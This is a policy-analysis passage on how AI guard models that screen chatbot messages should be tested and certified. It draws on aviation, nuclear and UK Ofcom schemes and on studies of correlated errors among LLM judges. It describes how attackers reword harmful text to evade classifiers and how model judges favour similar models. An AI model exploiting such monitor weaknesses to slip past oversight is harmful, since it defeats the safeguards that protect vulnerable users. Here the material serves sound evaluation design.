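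By 2012, a machine went through a government laboratory, then a simulated airport, then a trial at a real one, according to Baum (2012), who visited the test sites. At the simulated airport, staff replaced the test bags every six to 18 months and added new ones to reflect emerging threats. Manufacturers received sample threats and detailed feedback from a practice test. For the formal laboratory test, they set up the machine, trained its operators and left. Slides by Krenzien on the laboratory's work describe the formal test as pass or fail, with minimal briefings to the developer. Limiting feedback in this way makes it harder for developers to work out the hidden test from its results.

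Because of the secrecy, many manufacturers did not know what the detection standards were, according to Baum. Few products passed in the early years. At one point, the National Research Council counted three certified systems for checked bags, all from the same manufacturer.

Guard models differ from airport scanners in an important way, because anyone can download an open guard and experiment until something gets past it, while a terrorist cannot easily take a scanner home. A secret test can stop a vendor from tuning its guard to the test, but it can't stop attackers from finding the guard's weaknesses. Only the test items need to be secret, and a vendor should know the standard's definition of harm and required recall.

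### Secret test sets and public scrutiny

Public test sets lose their value once they enter training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has already happened to many. It calls for test items that a model can answer but cannot learn from, which testers could publish safely. Until that is practical, testers have to keep their test items secret.

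Even a hidden test can leak during use. If a vendor offers its guard only as an online service, the tester must send the prompts to the vendor's computers, where the vendor can read them. Contracts can forbid this, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that they depend on trust. It proposes running the test in a sealed computing environment that hides the prompts from the vendor and the model from the tester. Google DeepMind (2026) describes evaluations of this kind for its Gemini models. If the guard is downloadable, testers can avoid the problem more simply by running it on their own machines.

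Some testers use both public and private items. MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts in each language, and only the private ones count towards official results. Both sets come from the same pool, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* Memorising the public prompts would therefore help a developer little, but training on their general style might improve results on both sets while the model still fails on unfamiliar content. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) makes a similar objection to benchmarks with two test sets, because developers can still optimise too narrowly for the task.

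Hidden test sets also become less useful over time. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes measuring the quality of each prompt and keeping a reserve to replace those that are no longer useful. For a guard test, some replacements should use attacks and slang that appeared after the guard's training ended.

The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot see. Suleymanov and colleagues questioned roughly one in seven labels in their samples from two well-known datasets, which they could do only because the datasets were public. A secret test may contain just as many doubtful labels, and a vendor that failed it could not show that the test was wrong. *LLM Olympiad* adds that closed benchmarks make it harder to understand why a score has changed, and that developers can still try many versions privately and disclose only the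 best result.

Testers can recover some of this scrutiny without publishing the live items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies relying on a benchmark for compliance should disclose where its items came from, who wrote them, how difficult they are, whether anyone checked for contamination, and when the benchmark last had a major update. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, which would publish statistical summaries and release every item after retiring it.

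This compromise would suit guard models, except that some retired attack prompts would still work against guards in service, and publishing them would help attackers. The exam board could show those prompts to independent reviewers instead. A vendor should also have a right to appeal. Clinicians or other experts who did not help write the test would then recheck the items that the guard failed.

### An attempt at formal proof

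Even a good secret test covers only the attacks that someone thought to include. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove a property of a whole region of possible inputs.

The classifiers in the study turn each text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby positions. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

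Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 texts labelled toxic through each classifier and recorded their positions just before the last layer. They then drew a rotated box that fit closely around those positions. If every point in the box scored above the threshold, the classifier would flag every text whose position fell inside.

They did not have to check every point, because the lowest score is always at one corner of the box. To find that corner, they took each number's lower limit (*l*) if its weight (*w*) was positive and its upper limit (*u*) if the weight was negative:

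lowest total = Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*

Here *b* is a constant the classifier learned in training. Suppose there are only two numbers and *b* is zero. The first number runs from 1 to 3 and has a weight of 2, and the second runs from 0 to 4 and has a weight of −1. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4, or −2, which converts to a score of 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, the box fails.

The researchers trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three failed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. A failing corner does not prove that any real text would get past a classifier, because much of a box can be space that no text occupies. But each classifier also gave very low scores, between 0.002 and 0.07, to some of the toxic texts the researchers had used to draw the boxes.

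This confirms that the classifiers miss real toxic texts, but it also weakens the case for the proof. A single box around every known example is bound to fail if the classifier misses any of them, and ordinary testing would have found that miss. The method would be more valuable if a classifier passed, because a pass would cover texts that nobody had tried.

The researchers also used a less strict method. They fitted one or more bell-shaped clouds to the positions of the toxic texts, then calculated how much of each cloud lay above the threshold. They call this share the certified coverage. They used a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, and then one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a separate test:

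| Classifier | Recall in the test, balanced threshold | Certified coverage, balanced threshold | Certified coverage, low threshold | Harmless texts flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds were the same. BERT's coverage rose from 55% to 100% at the low threshold, but BERT then flagged more than half of the harmless texts.

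Certified coverage and recall measure different things. The Llama classifier caught every toxic text in the test but had lower coverage than GPT-2, which missed 15% of them. The researchers fitted different kinds of cloud to different classifiers, so the coverage percentages partly reflect how well each cloud matched the data. A regulator should not conclude from them that GPT-2 was the safest of the three.

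The proof leaves out most of what a deployer needs to know. The researchers tested their own classifiers, not guards that companies sell or release, and they covered only toxicity. A guard for suicidal messages would need its own set of examples, and the certificate would not cover kinds of message missing from that set. The method also cannot turn a failing point back into text, so a developer learns that a weakness exists but gets no example of a message that exposes it.

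Most importantly, the proof covers only the last layer. The earlier layers determine a text's position, and an attacker can move a harmful message outside the region by rewording it. A classifier that passed could still miss that message.

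## Choosing who tests, who certifies, and how separate they must be

A tester chooses the test messages, settles doubtful labels and decides when to stop testing. Someone who profits from a pass can influence all of these choices without falsifying anything. Regulated industries therefore separate the people who build a product from the people who check it. This separation, called organisational independence, depends on who pays the checkers, who employs them and who makes the final decision.

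A guard model also needs technical independence, meaning it doesn't tend to fail on the same inputs as the model it checks. Organisational independence does not guarantee this. An outside laboratory with no stake in the result might grade a chatbot's answers with a guard built on the same base model, and the guard might approve the chatbot's bad advice.

### Separation in aviation and industrial safety

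DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, sets a low bar for organisational independence. A check counts as independent if anyone other than the item's developer performs it, even a colleague on the same team. Level A requires independence for 30 of its 71 objectives, and level D requires it for only two of its 26.

The standard also allows a tool to replace the second person. This would be a loophole for guard models. A chatbot company could call its guard an independent check because different engineers built it, even if the guard and the chatbot learned from the same data.

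IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, requires more separation as the possible harm grows. For parts of the safety assessment, it sets the minimum by the consequences of a failure:

| Possible consequence | Familiar, simple design | New or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person | Independent department |
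| Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

An independent organisation must have separate management and resources, although a large company can sometimes meet this requirement with a unit of its own.

The companion chatbot's row depends on whether the assessor counts harm per missed message or per weakness in the guard. Each missed message concerns one person, which suggests the second row. But a guard that misses a phrase once will probably miss it every time, so a single weakness could contribute to several deaths. That would suggest the third row, which would require an independent organisation because language models are new and complex.

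### Conflicts of interest in testing and certification

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to identify threats to its impartiality and remove or minimise them. It doesn't prohibit a company from owning the laboratory that tests its products, so a deployer that receives a report from an accredited laboratory should still ask who owns the laboratory.

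ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, is stricter. A certifier must not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. The person who decides whether to grant the certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. A sister company may sell advice, but the staff who manage and decide certifications must not be involved in that work. The certifier must not suggest that buying the advice will make certification easier.

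EU law adds rules for notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments designate to assess regulated products. Under the AI Act, they must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They must also avoid work that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. Many EU product laws also prohibit tying assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments.

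The provider still chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a lenient body could attract more business. A provider seeking an AI Act assessment must declare that it has not made the same application to another body. This prevents it from applying to several bodies at once, but it can still apply to another if it fails.

Companies that certify AI products often sell related services. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* offers training, advice and certification under UL 3115, the company's own framework for assessing AI products. The company may keep these services separate enough to avoid a conflict of interest, but it does not explain how in its description of them. Before relying on such a certificate, a deployer should ask whether the certifier or a related company advised the guard's vendor, and whether anyone worked on both the advice and the certification.

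A vendor can also influence a published comparison without paying for a particular result. When a vendor is a partner, as NVIDIA was in Artificial Analysis's comparison of guards, the comparison may still be fair, but a regulator shouldn't have to assume so. Readers should find out who chose the datasets and whether the partner could have delayed or stopped publication.

### How nuclear plants qualify their inspections

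Nuclear plants divide the work more carefully. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a body led by nuclear utilities, published its first method for qualifying crack inspections in 1995. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Inspection Qualification* (2010), an overview for non-specialists, contrasts the ENIQ method with the American ASME code, which prescribes tests for ultrasonic inspections of certain components. The ENIQ method is more flexible and can apply to any component or inspection technique.

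The fifth version, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), gives each party its own job:

| Party | Job at a nuclear plant | Equivalent for a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | States what the inspection must find, and takes ultimate responsibility for the procedure and the case for it | Deployer |
| Inspection vendor | Carries out the inspection, and may write the procedure and the case for it | Guard's vendor |
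| Qualification body | Plans the trials, assesses the evidence and issues certificates | Outside assessor |
| Regulator | Defines or reviews the basic requirements, and checks that the operator meets them | Regulator |

If the law requires qualification, the regulator has to approve the inspection separately, using the certificate as evidence rather than as approval. The same arrangement would suit guard models because it would let a regulator use private certifiers and still make the decision itself.

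The operator starts by describing the component, the flaws that matter and the required detection rate. If nobody can specify the types and positions of the flaws, ENIQ considers qualification impossible. By the same logic, nobody could qualify a guard against "harmful content" in general, but "messages in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts" is specific enough to start with.

Test pieces can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur, so trials alone are rarely enough. The operator or vendor also writes a **technical justification**, which collects all the evidence that the inspection works. It can include physical reasoning, mathematical models, laboratory studies and experience from other plants. It explains why success on the test flaws should carry over to other flaws.

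The justification also lists the essential parameters, which are the conditions that strongly affect the result, and gives how far each may vary. For a guard, these parameters would include the language, message length, policy text and threshold. Any shortcomings must appear in the justification and on the certificate.

The comparison with guards is weakest here. An engineer can use physics to explain why a crack at one angle returns a fainter echo than a crack at another, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a guard flags one phrase and passes another. A guard's justification would therefore have to rely almost entirely on test results, and it would be much harder to argue that those results would hold for untested messages.

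In an open practical trial, the inspectors know where the flaws are and explain their results in detail to the qualification body. In a blind trial, they don't know where the flaws are. ENIQ prefers open trials for procedures and equipment. For inspectors, it allows blind trials, examinations or existing personnel certificates. Qualifying inspectors separately from procedures and equipment makes it easier to see whether a failure comes from the person or the method.

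During blind trials, the qualification body hides the identifying marks on test pieces, supervises the inspectors continuously and makes sure they take no data away. Test pieces that inspectors have practised on cannot appear in a blind trial.

ENIQ recognises three types of qualification body. Type 1 is an independent outside organisation, type 2 is a permanent and independent part of the utility, and type 3 is a panel that meets for a single qualification. An in-house body that has to be independent needs a quality system to protect it from commercial and operational pressure.

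ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) bases the qualification level mainly on how important the component is to safety and whether anything besides the inspection protects it. Higher levels generally require a more independent body. The operator sets the level, sometimes with the regulator's agreement, and the qualification body decides what evidence that level needs. A chatbot operator would be tempted to choose a low level to save money, so for guard models the regulator should set it.

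### ENIQ's rules for machine learning

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) describes four ways to use a model to analyse inspection data. The model can recheck data that a person has analysed, or alert a person who still reads all of it. It can also pick out suspicious areas so that the person reads only those, or do the whole analysis alone.

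ENIQ concludes that the model needs qualification in all four cases. This is stricter than the aviation rules, under which a guard needs no qualification if a person independently judges every answer. ENIQ is concerned that the model's results may influence the analyst even when the two analyses are supposed to be separate. A chatbot company could reduce this risk by hiding the guard's verdicts until its reviewers have recorded their own, but ENIQ's rule is safer if the reviewers see the verdicts first.

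When people read only what the model marks as suspicious, ENIQ considers the model responsible for everything else, so the model's qualification must focus on whether it detects and locates flaws. The same reasoning applies to a deployer whose staff review only flagged messages.

Developers must freeze the model before qualification, so that it no longer learns. ENIQ recommends a single blind trial instead of separate open and blind ones, since the human operator matters less. The trial data must be independent of the data used to train and tune the model. The trial should cover the hardest flaws, which may include types that were scarce in training. An assessor designing such a trial for a guard model would need the vendor to disclose what was in the training data.

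ENIQ also suggests watching for a rise in false alarms. Most inspected material has no flaws, so a model given unfamiliar data has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw. For a guard, this would give only a partial warning, because new slang for suicide might pass as ordinary chat and leave the false alarm rate unchanged.

*Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* reports consultations with qualification bodies, which considered ENIQ's framework flexible enough for inspection systems with a machine-learning component.

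### Separate authors, shared mistakes

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They used the same specification but did not work together.

Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about 10 times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

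Some cases were harder than others, and different programmers got the same ones wrong. The experiment used students and a single problem, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The explanation probably applies to guards too, because an indirect or ambiguous message is hard for any of them.

Language models have more in common than those students' programs, since many learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

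One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides, using the formula for reworded test messages with judges in place of versions. Nine judges from seven model families had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

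Other studies found the same pattern on different tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation but did not remove it. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, whereas Kohli's panel was never clearly better than its best judge.

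These studies were not about guards screening suicidal messages. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) observes that security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards without measuring whether the safeguards fail on different inputs.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a correct model could be outvoted. A deployer with several guards would do better to flag a message whenever any of them does, because a miss is worse than a false alarm.

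### Two guards that each miss 5%

Suppose the companion chatbot's deployer adds a second guard that also misses 5% of suicidal messages, and flags a message if either guard flags it. The pair's miss rate is 5% multiplied by the share of the first guard's misses that the second guard also misses.

If the errors are independent, the second guard misses 5% of what the first one misses. Together they miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is two or three of the 1,000 suicidal messages a day. If the second guard misses half of what the first one misses, together they miss 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is 25 messages a day, ten times as many as with independent errors.

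Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula that connects this to the correlations in the studies. For two guards with the same miss rate *m* and an error correlation of *ρ*, it becomes:

joint miss rate = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Error correlation | Where the correlation comes from | Pair misses | Messages missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.24 | Different models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 1.4% | 14 |
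| 0.34 | Different families in *SynthAVE* | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.47 | Second guard misses half of the first guard's misses | 2.5% | 25 |
| 0.53 | Same family in *SynthAVE* | 2.8% | 28 |

The measured correlations come from other tasks and are not specific to misses, so the table is only illustrative. But it shows that 2.5% is not an especially pessimistic assumption, and that the deployer could not reach its 1% target at any measured correlation. Meeting that target would require the second guard to catch at least four-fifths of the first guard's misses.

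The second guard could still be worth having, since cutting daily misses from 50 to 25 is a large improvement, but it would also add false alarms. If both guards have 99% specificity, the pair would raise between 9,990 and 19,980 false alarms a day, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same message.

A deployer can't use two vendors' separate recall figures to work out how often both guards will miss the same harmful message. It has to run both guards on the same harmful messages and count the ones that both miss. The sample sizes for a single guard also apply to the pair, so if both guards miss none of the same messages in a sample of 299, the deployer can rule out a joint miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

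*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to look for promising pairs before testing. The study compressed the writing of 38 models with ordinary file-compression software. If two models' texts compress unusually well together, the models probably write in similar ways. The least similar pairs had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. However, the overall relationship was weak, and the failures were on exam-style questions. The method also needs longer text than the one-word verdicts that many guards return, so it can help with a shortlist but cannot replace the joint test.

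### When one vendor sells the model and the guard

OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral release both general-purpose models and guards. A deployer that takes both from the same company has an organisational problem, because the vendor has little reason to publicise cases where its guard misses its model's bad answers. The deployer may also have a technical problem if the guard and model share training data or a base model.

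Kim and colleagues found that language models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. The judges shared some of the other models' wrong answers and therefore marked them as correct. Buying the guard from a different provider might not be enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges' scores for 39 models, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it.

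Buying the guard and the main model from one vendor can have an advantage. The vendor knows where its model fails and can train the guard on those failures, which a competitor may never have seen. A ban on such pairings would therefore be too crude. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers. For the companion chatbot, an assessor could collect messages that the main model handled badly and measure the guard's recall on only those messages. If recall falls from 95% overall to 60% on that set, the guard is a poor backup for that model, regardless of who made it.

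### Are there enough independent auditors?

The usual objection to compulsory outside checks is that too few people can do them. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, warned that experts in both AI and certification were too rare for governments to oversee certification properly. It also observed that certifiers invest only when they expect customers. Legislatures hesitate to require certification when there are no qualified certifiers, but there is little demand for certifiers until the law requires certification.

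Proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal with the shortage in different ways. The legal protection in California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced, would have created demand for certifiers. The state could have withdrawn approval from a certifying body that lost its independence from the AI industry. But certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient, since developers could choose among them.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance starts by planning a code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, which could later support a professional register. These measures should produce better auditors, but they will take time to work, and chatbots are already in use.

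Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, developers should use independent external evaluators unless they search for qualified ones and cannot find any. This exception is realistic, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard.

In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance for the leading AI companies. The lowest involves time-limited audits, and the highest continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Using graded levels seems the best answer to the shortage, because auditors can begin with what they already know how to do.

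The objection is also weaker for guard models than for whole AI companies. Auditing a leading laboratory requires rare expertise and access to its secrets. Testing a guard that detects suicidal messages requires clinicians, trained annotators, a statistician and engineers who can run the software, most of whom don't have to be AI specialists. ENIQ's panels, each formed for a single qualification, show how a regulator could assemble such a team without waiting for a permanent industry to form.

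Some companies will object that outsiders don't understand their systems well enough. ENIQ deals with this by letting the operator or vendor explain the system in a technical justification, but not decide whether it passes. The qualification body assesses the justification and runs the trials.

The regulator could also do the work itself. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can accredit detection technology or appoint someone else to do so.

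### A graded rule for guard models

A regulator could require more independence as the possible harm increases, as IEC 61508 and ENIQ do:

| What depends on the guard | Who tests it and decides | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild harm, such as bad language | Someone who did not build or adjust the guard | Recall on content that the main model handles badly |
| Serious harm, with other tested safeguards in place | A department outside the product team's control, or an outside laboratory | The same, plus joint misses for any safeguards the deployer counts together |
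| Possible deaths, or a decision to drop other checks | An outside body that sells neither the guard nor advice to the deployer or vendor | The same, using secret test items chosen by the outside body |

The companion chatbot belongs in the bottom row. A guard that grades safety tests also belongs there if the company uses its results to cancel human testing, because fewer people are left to notice what the guard misses.

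The regulator should decide which row applies and, for the bottom row, also assign the assessor. The deployer or vendor can still pay, as long as the fee is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the result. The assessor should send every result to the regulator, including failed attempts.

If no suitable outside body exists yet, the regulator could accept a temporary panel with a majority of outside members. The certificate should name the members and their interests, and it should expire on a fixed date. Without an expiry date, the temporary arrangement could become permanent, because nobody would have much reason to set up a proper assessor.

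Even the mildest row includes a check of technical independence, because an honest and well-separated tester can still approve a guard that shares the main model's weaknesses. The check also takes fairly little work, since a deployer that has already tested its main model only needs to run the guard on the messages that the model handled badly.

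## Auditing the developer's evidence or testing the tool: the United Kingdom's scheme

An independent assessor can test a guard model or examine the developer's evidence of how well it works. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, has recommended the second method for software that detects terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) online. Ofcom knows of no other regulator that has tried to accredit such software.

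On 4 September 2026, following Ofcom's advice, the government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), the draft that accompanied that advice in May, sets out the scoring rules. The Secretary of State decided the final wording, so a developer should check its application against the September text.

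### How Ofcom can make a service use detection software

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can send a Technology Notice to a search engine or to a service where users encounter each other's content, such as a social network. The notice can require the service to use accredited software to find and remove terrorism content in public posts, and child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content in public posts or private messages. For CSEA content, Ofcom can instead require the service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain suitable software.

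Ofcom's codes of practice, which recommend ways of complying with the Act, already recommend that some services use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. But Ofcom explains that the codes can't recommend software that analyses users' private messages, although a notice can require it.

Several steps come before a notice:

1. The Secretary of State publishes minimum standards of accuracy.
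2. A developer applies for accreditation, and Ofcom or a body it appoints decides whether the product meets the standards.
3. Ofcom obtains a report on the service in question from a "skilled person", who can be an individual or a firm.
4. Ofcom sends the service a warning notice that names the product and invites objections.
5. Ofcom decides whether a notice is necessary and proportionate. It considers how common the content is, what the service already does about it, the risks to free expression and privacy, and whether a less intrusive measure would work.

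The notice can impose requirements for up to 36 months. Before that period ends, Ofcom must review how much the service used the software and how effective the software was. The service can use human moderators alongside the software. Ofcom can order the service to run a complaints procedure for users whose content it removes.

Accreditation therefore only makes a product eligible for a notice, and Ofcom states that it is not an endorsement. Each accreditation covers a single product. Cyacomb, a safety technology company, argued that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general, but Ofcom replied that Parliament would have said so if it had intended that. The Act's rules on codes of practice refer to a "kind of" technology, but its section on notices does not.

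### Four principles and 16 objectives

The draft groups its 16 objectives under four principles:

| Principle | What the evidence must cover | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Performance metrics, quality of datasets, reproducible results, comparison with expert human judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | Bias, data processing, whether people can understand the product's decisions | 30% |
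| Robustness | Secure development, stable performance over time, recovery from failures, reliable operation, resistance to attack | 30% |
| Maintainability | Management of risks and updates, quality assurance, data retention, customer feedback | 10% |

For each objective, the assessor asks a set of questions and grades the developer's evidence on each one. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, and evidence with notable limitations earns 1. The grade is 0 if the evidence falls short of that or appears to be misleading or inaccurate. The score for the objective is then:

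score = 100 × points earned / (5 × number of questions)

A principle's score is calculated with the same formula from all the questions under it, so objectives with more questions count for more. A product needs at least 80 for the performance metrics objective, 40 for every other objective, 60 for each principle, and 60 overall.

Five of the illustrative questions Ofcom has published are on performance metrics. They cover overall results, difficult cases, long-term studies, the effect of different kinds of input, and the product's confidence scores. Each is worth up to five points, so a developer with four full marks and a zero gets 20 of the 25 points, a score of 80, and passes, while one with three full marks and two ones gets 17 points, a score of 68, and fails.

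Oddly, the developer that failed had some evidence for every question, while the one that passed had no acceptable evidence for one of them. The zero might even have been for misleading evidence, and it could be on the question about overall results. Ofcom could fix this by treating misleading evidence as grounds for rejecting the whole application.

The scoring gives little credit for weak evidence. A developer with a 1 on every question scores only 20 and fails every objective. The share of full marks a product needs depends on its other grades:

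| Score needed | Full marks needed if the other grades are all 1 | Full marks needed if the other grades are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% of questions | 40% of questions |
| 60 | 50% | 60% |
| 80 | 75% | 80% |

The overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores:

overall score = 0.3*T* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.1*M*

*T*, *F*, *R* and *M* are the scores for technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. The weights add up to 1, so a product that scores at least 60 on every principle also scores at least 60 overall. A product that passes all four principles therefore always passes overall. Failing any principle leads to rejection whatever the overall score, so neither the overall threshold nor the weights affect which products pass.

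If a developer had no access to the training data or to the content its software processes, and has a valid reason for lacking evidence on certain objectives, the assessor leaves those objectives out of the calculation. Two of the three fairness objectives can be left out this way. A product could then pass on fairness solely because people can understand its decisions, without any evidence about bias. Companies that build guards on another company's base model might try to use this exception, although they should at least be able to test the finished guard for bias.

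### No maximum miss rate

A score of 80 for performance metrics describes the quality of the developer's evidence, not the percentage of illegal content the software catches. The results must show that the product can detect the content and is suitable for the setting it was designed for, but the draft sets no maximum rate of misses or false alarms.

The draft defines the false positive rate (one minus specificity), which every developer must report, but not the false negative rate, or miss rate. Ofcom's separate glossary defines the miss rate, and the illustrative questions list it among the other metrics a developer may report.

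Suppose one product misses 5% of illegal content and another misses 40%. Both could get high marks if their developers tested them thoroughly and documented the results well. An assessor might object to the second product, but the draft contains no figure that would justify rejecting it.

The emphasis on false alarms reflects the purpose of accreditation. According to Ofcom, the Act includes accreditation to safeguard users' rights by reducing the risk that software wrongly flags lawful content. When software scans private messages, a false alarm can lead a moderator to read an innocent person's conversation.

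A single maximum miss rate would also be hard to set for all the products the scheme covers. Hash matching finds only copies of known material, while a classifier can recognise new material but may raise more false alarms. Ofcom chose broad principles partly to allow for these differences. It could still have set a separate maximum for each type of product, or required every developer to state its miss rate and explain why it was acceptable.

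### Why Ofcom left out independent testing

Ofcom originally considered adding independent testing to the audit. Its *Consultation* (2024), which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, covered an audit of every product and a possible second stage for those that passed, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would have tested all the products in a category on the same data. Ofcom would also have calculated benchmarked thresholds for a list of metrics, which would have supplied the kind of numbers that the audit lacks.

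The consultancy PUBLIC estimated the costs in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025):

| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| First year | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

Testing would therefore add roughly £1 million to £7.5 million in the first year. PUBLIC expected 40 to 80 applicants in each accreditation period, so that works out at about £12,000 to £190,000 per applicant. If Ofcom passed this cost on, it would be a lot for a small developer, but it is modest for a national scheme that could lead to the scanning of millions of people's private messages.

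The test data would be a harder problem. Few organisations can lawfully handle child abuse images, and testers would need formal agreements with those organisations and a highly secure place to run the software. Cloud hosting is legal, but the people PUBLIC consulted preferred testing on the assessor's own premises.

Ofcom gives cost and complexity as reasons for leaving testing out. Accreditation is voluntary, so an expensive process could deter developers from applying. If no product is accredited, Ofcom has none that it can order a service to use. Ofcom therefore tried to keep the standards no higher than necessary. It also accepts that if no product met them, this would probably be because none was accurate enough.

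Developers may have little reason to apply anyway. Potential applicants told PUBLIC they would want commercial benefits such as credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. Two child protection charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, suggested making accreditation a publicly recognised certification. Ofcom rejected this because accreditation only establishes whether Ofcom could consider a product for a notice. An independent test might have made accreditation more attractive to developers with good products, since it would have given them a result customers could trust.

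PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and that assessing each product would then take 4 to 9 months. If the work began when the government published the standards, the first accreditations would come between July 2027 and August 2028.

### Can an auditor trust the developer's tests?

Ofcom acknowledges a serious weakness in relying on developers' results. Even if it told developers which datasets to use, it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly. A developer could process the data before the test, or adjust the results afterwards, to make the product look more accurate.

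Ofcom cites this as a reason not to prescribe datasets for the audit. It is also a strong reason for independent testing, because an assessor that runs the software itself doesn't have to trust the developer's account. An audit might expose a careless developer through gaps and contradictions in its documents, but a dishonest developer could submit consistent documents with false figures.

The audit has some protection against this. Under the illustrative questions, a developer needs independent verification of its results to get full marks on overall performance. Ofcom's glossary defines an independent evaluator as unbiased and not directly involved with the technology, which doesn't clearly rule out a consultant the developer chose and paid. A developer could also miss full marks on that question and still reach 80 with the other four. A sufficiently senior person at the company must approve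 each application, but Ofcom accepts that this does not guarantee accuracy.

An audit can still find problems that a test would miss. A guard could do well in a test even though its developer has no plan for handling failures, doesn't monitor performance and stores sensitive data badly. An audit can also reveal that the developer tested only in English or tuned the product on its own test data. Ofcom's original idea of auditing every product and then testing those that passed was therefore a good one. It would have reserved the expensive tests for developers that had already done their own work properly.

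Before Ofcom issues a notice, it will consider whether to commission independent tests of the product's compatibility with the service. These could be more informative than a general test because they could use the service's own content and systems, but they are optional and would come after accreditation. The Act also lets the Secretary of State replace the minimum standards, following advice from Ofcom, so later standards could require testing.

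### Objections from companies, police and rights groups

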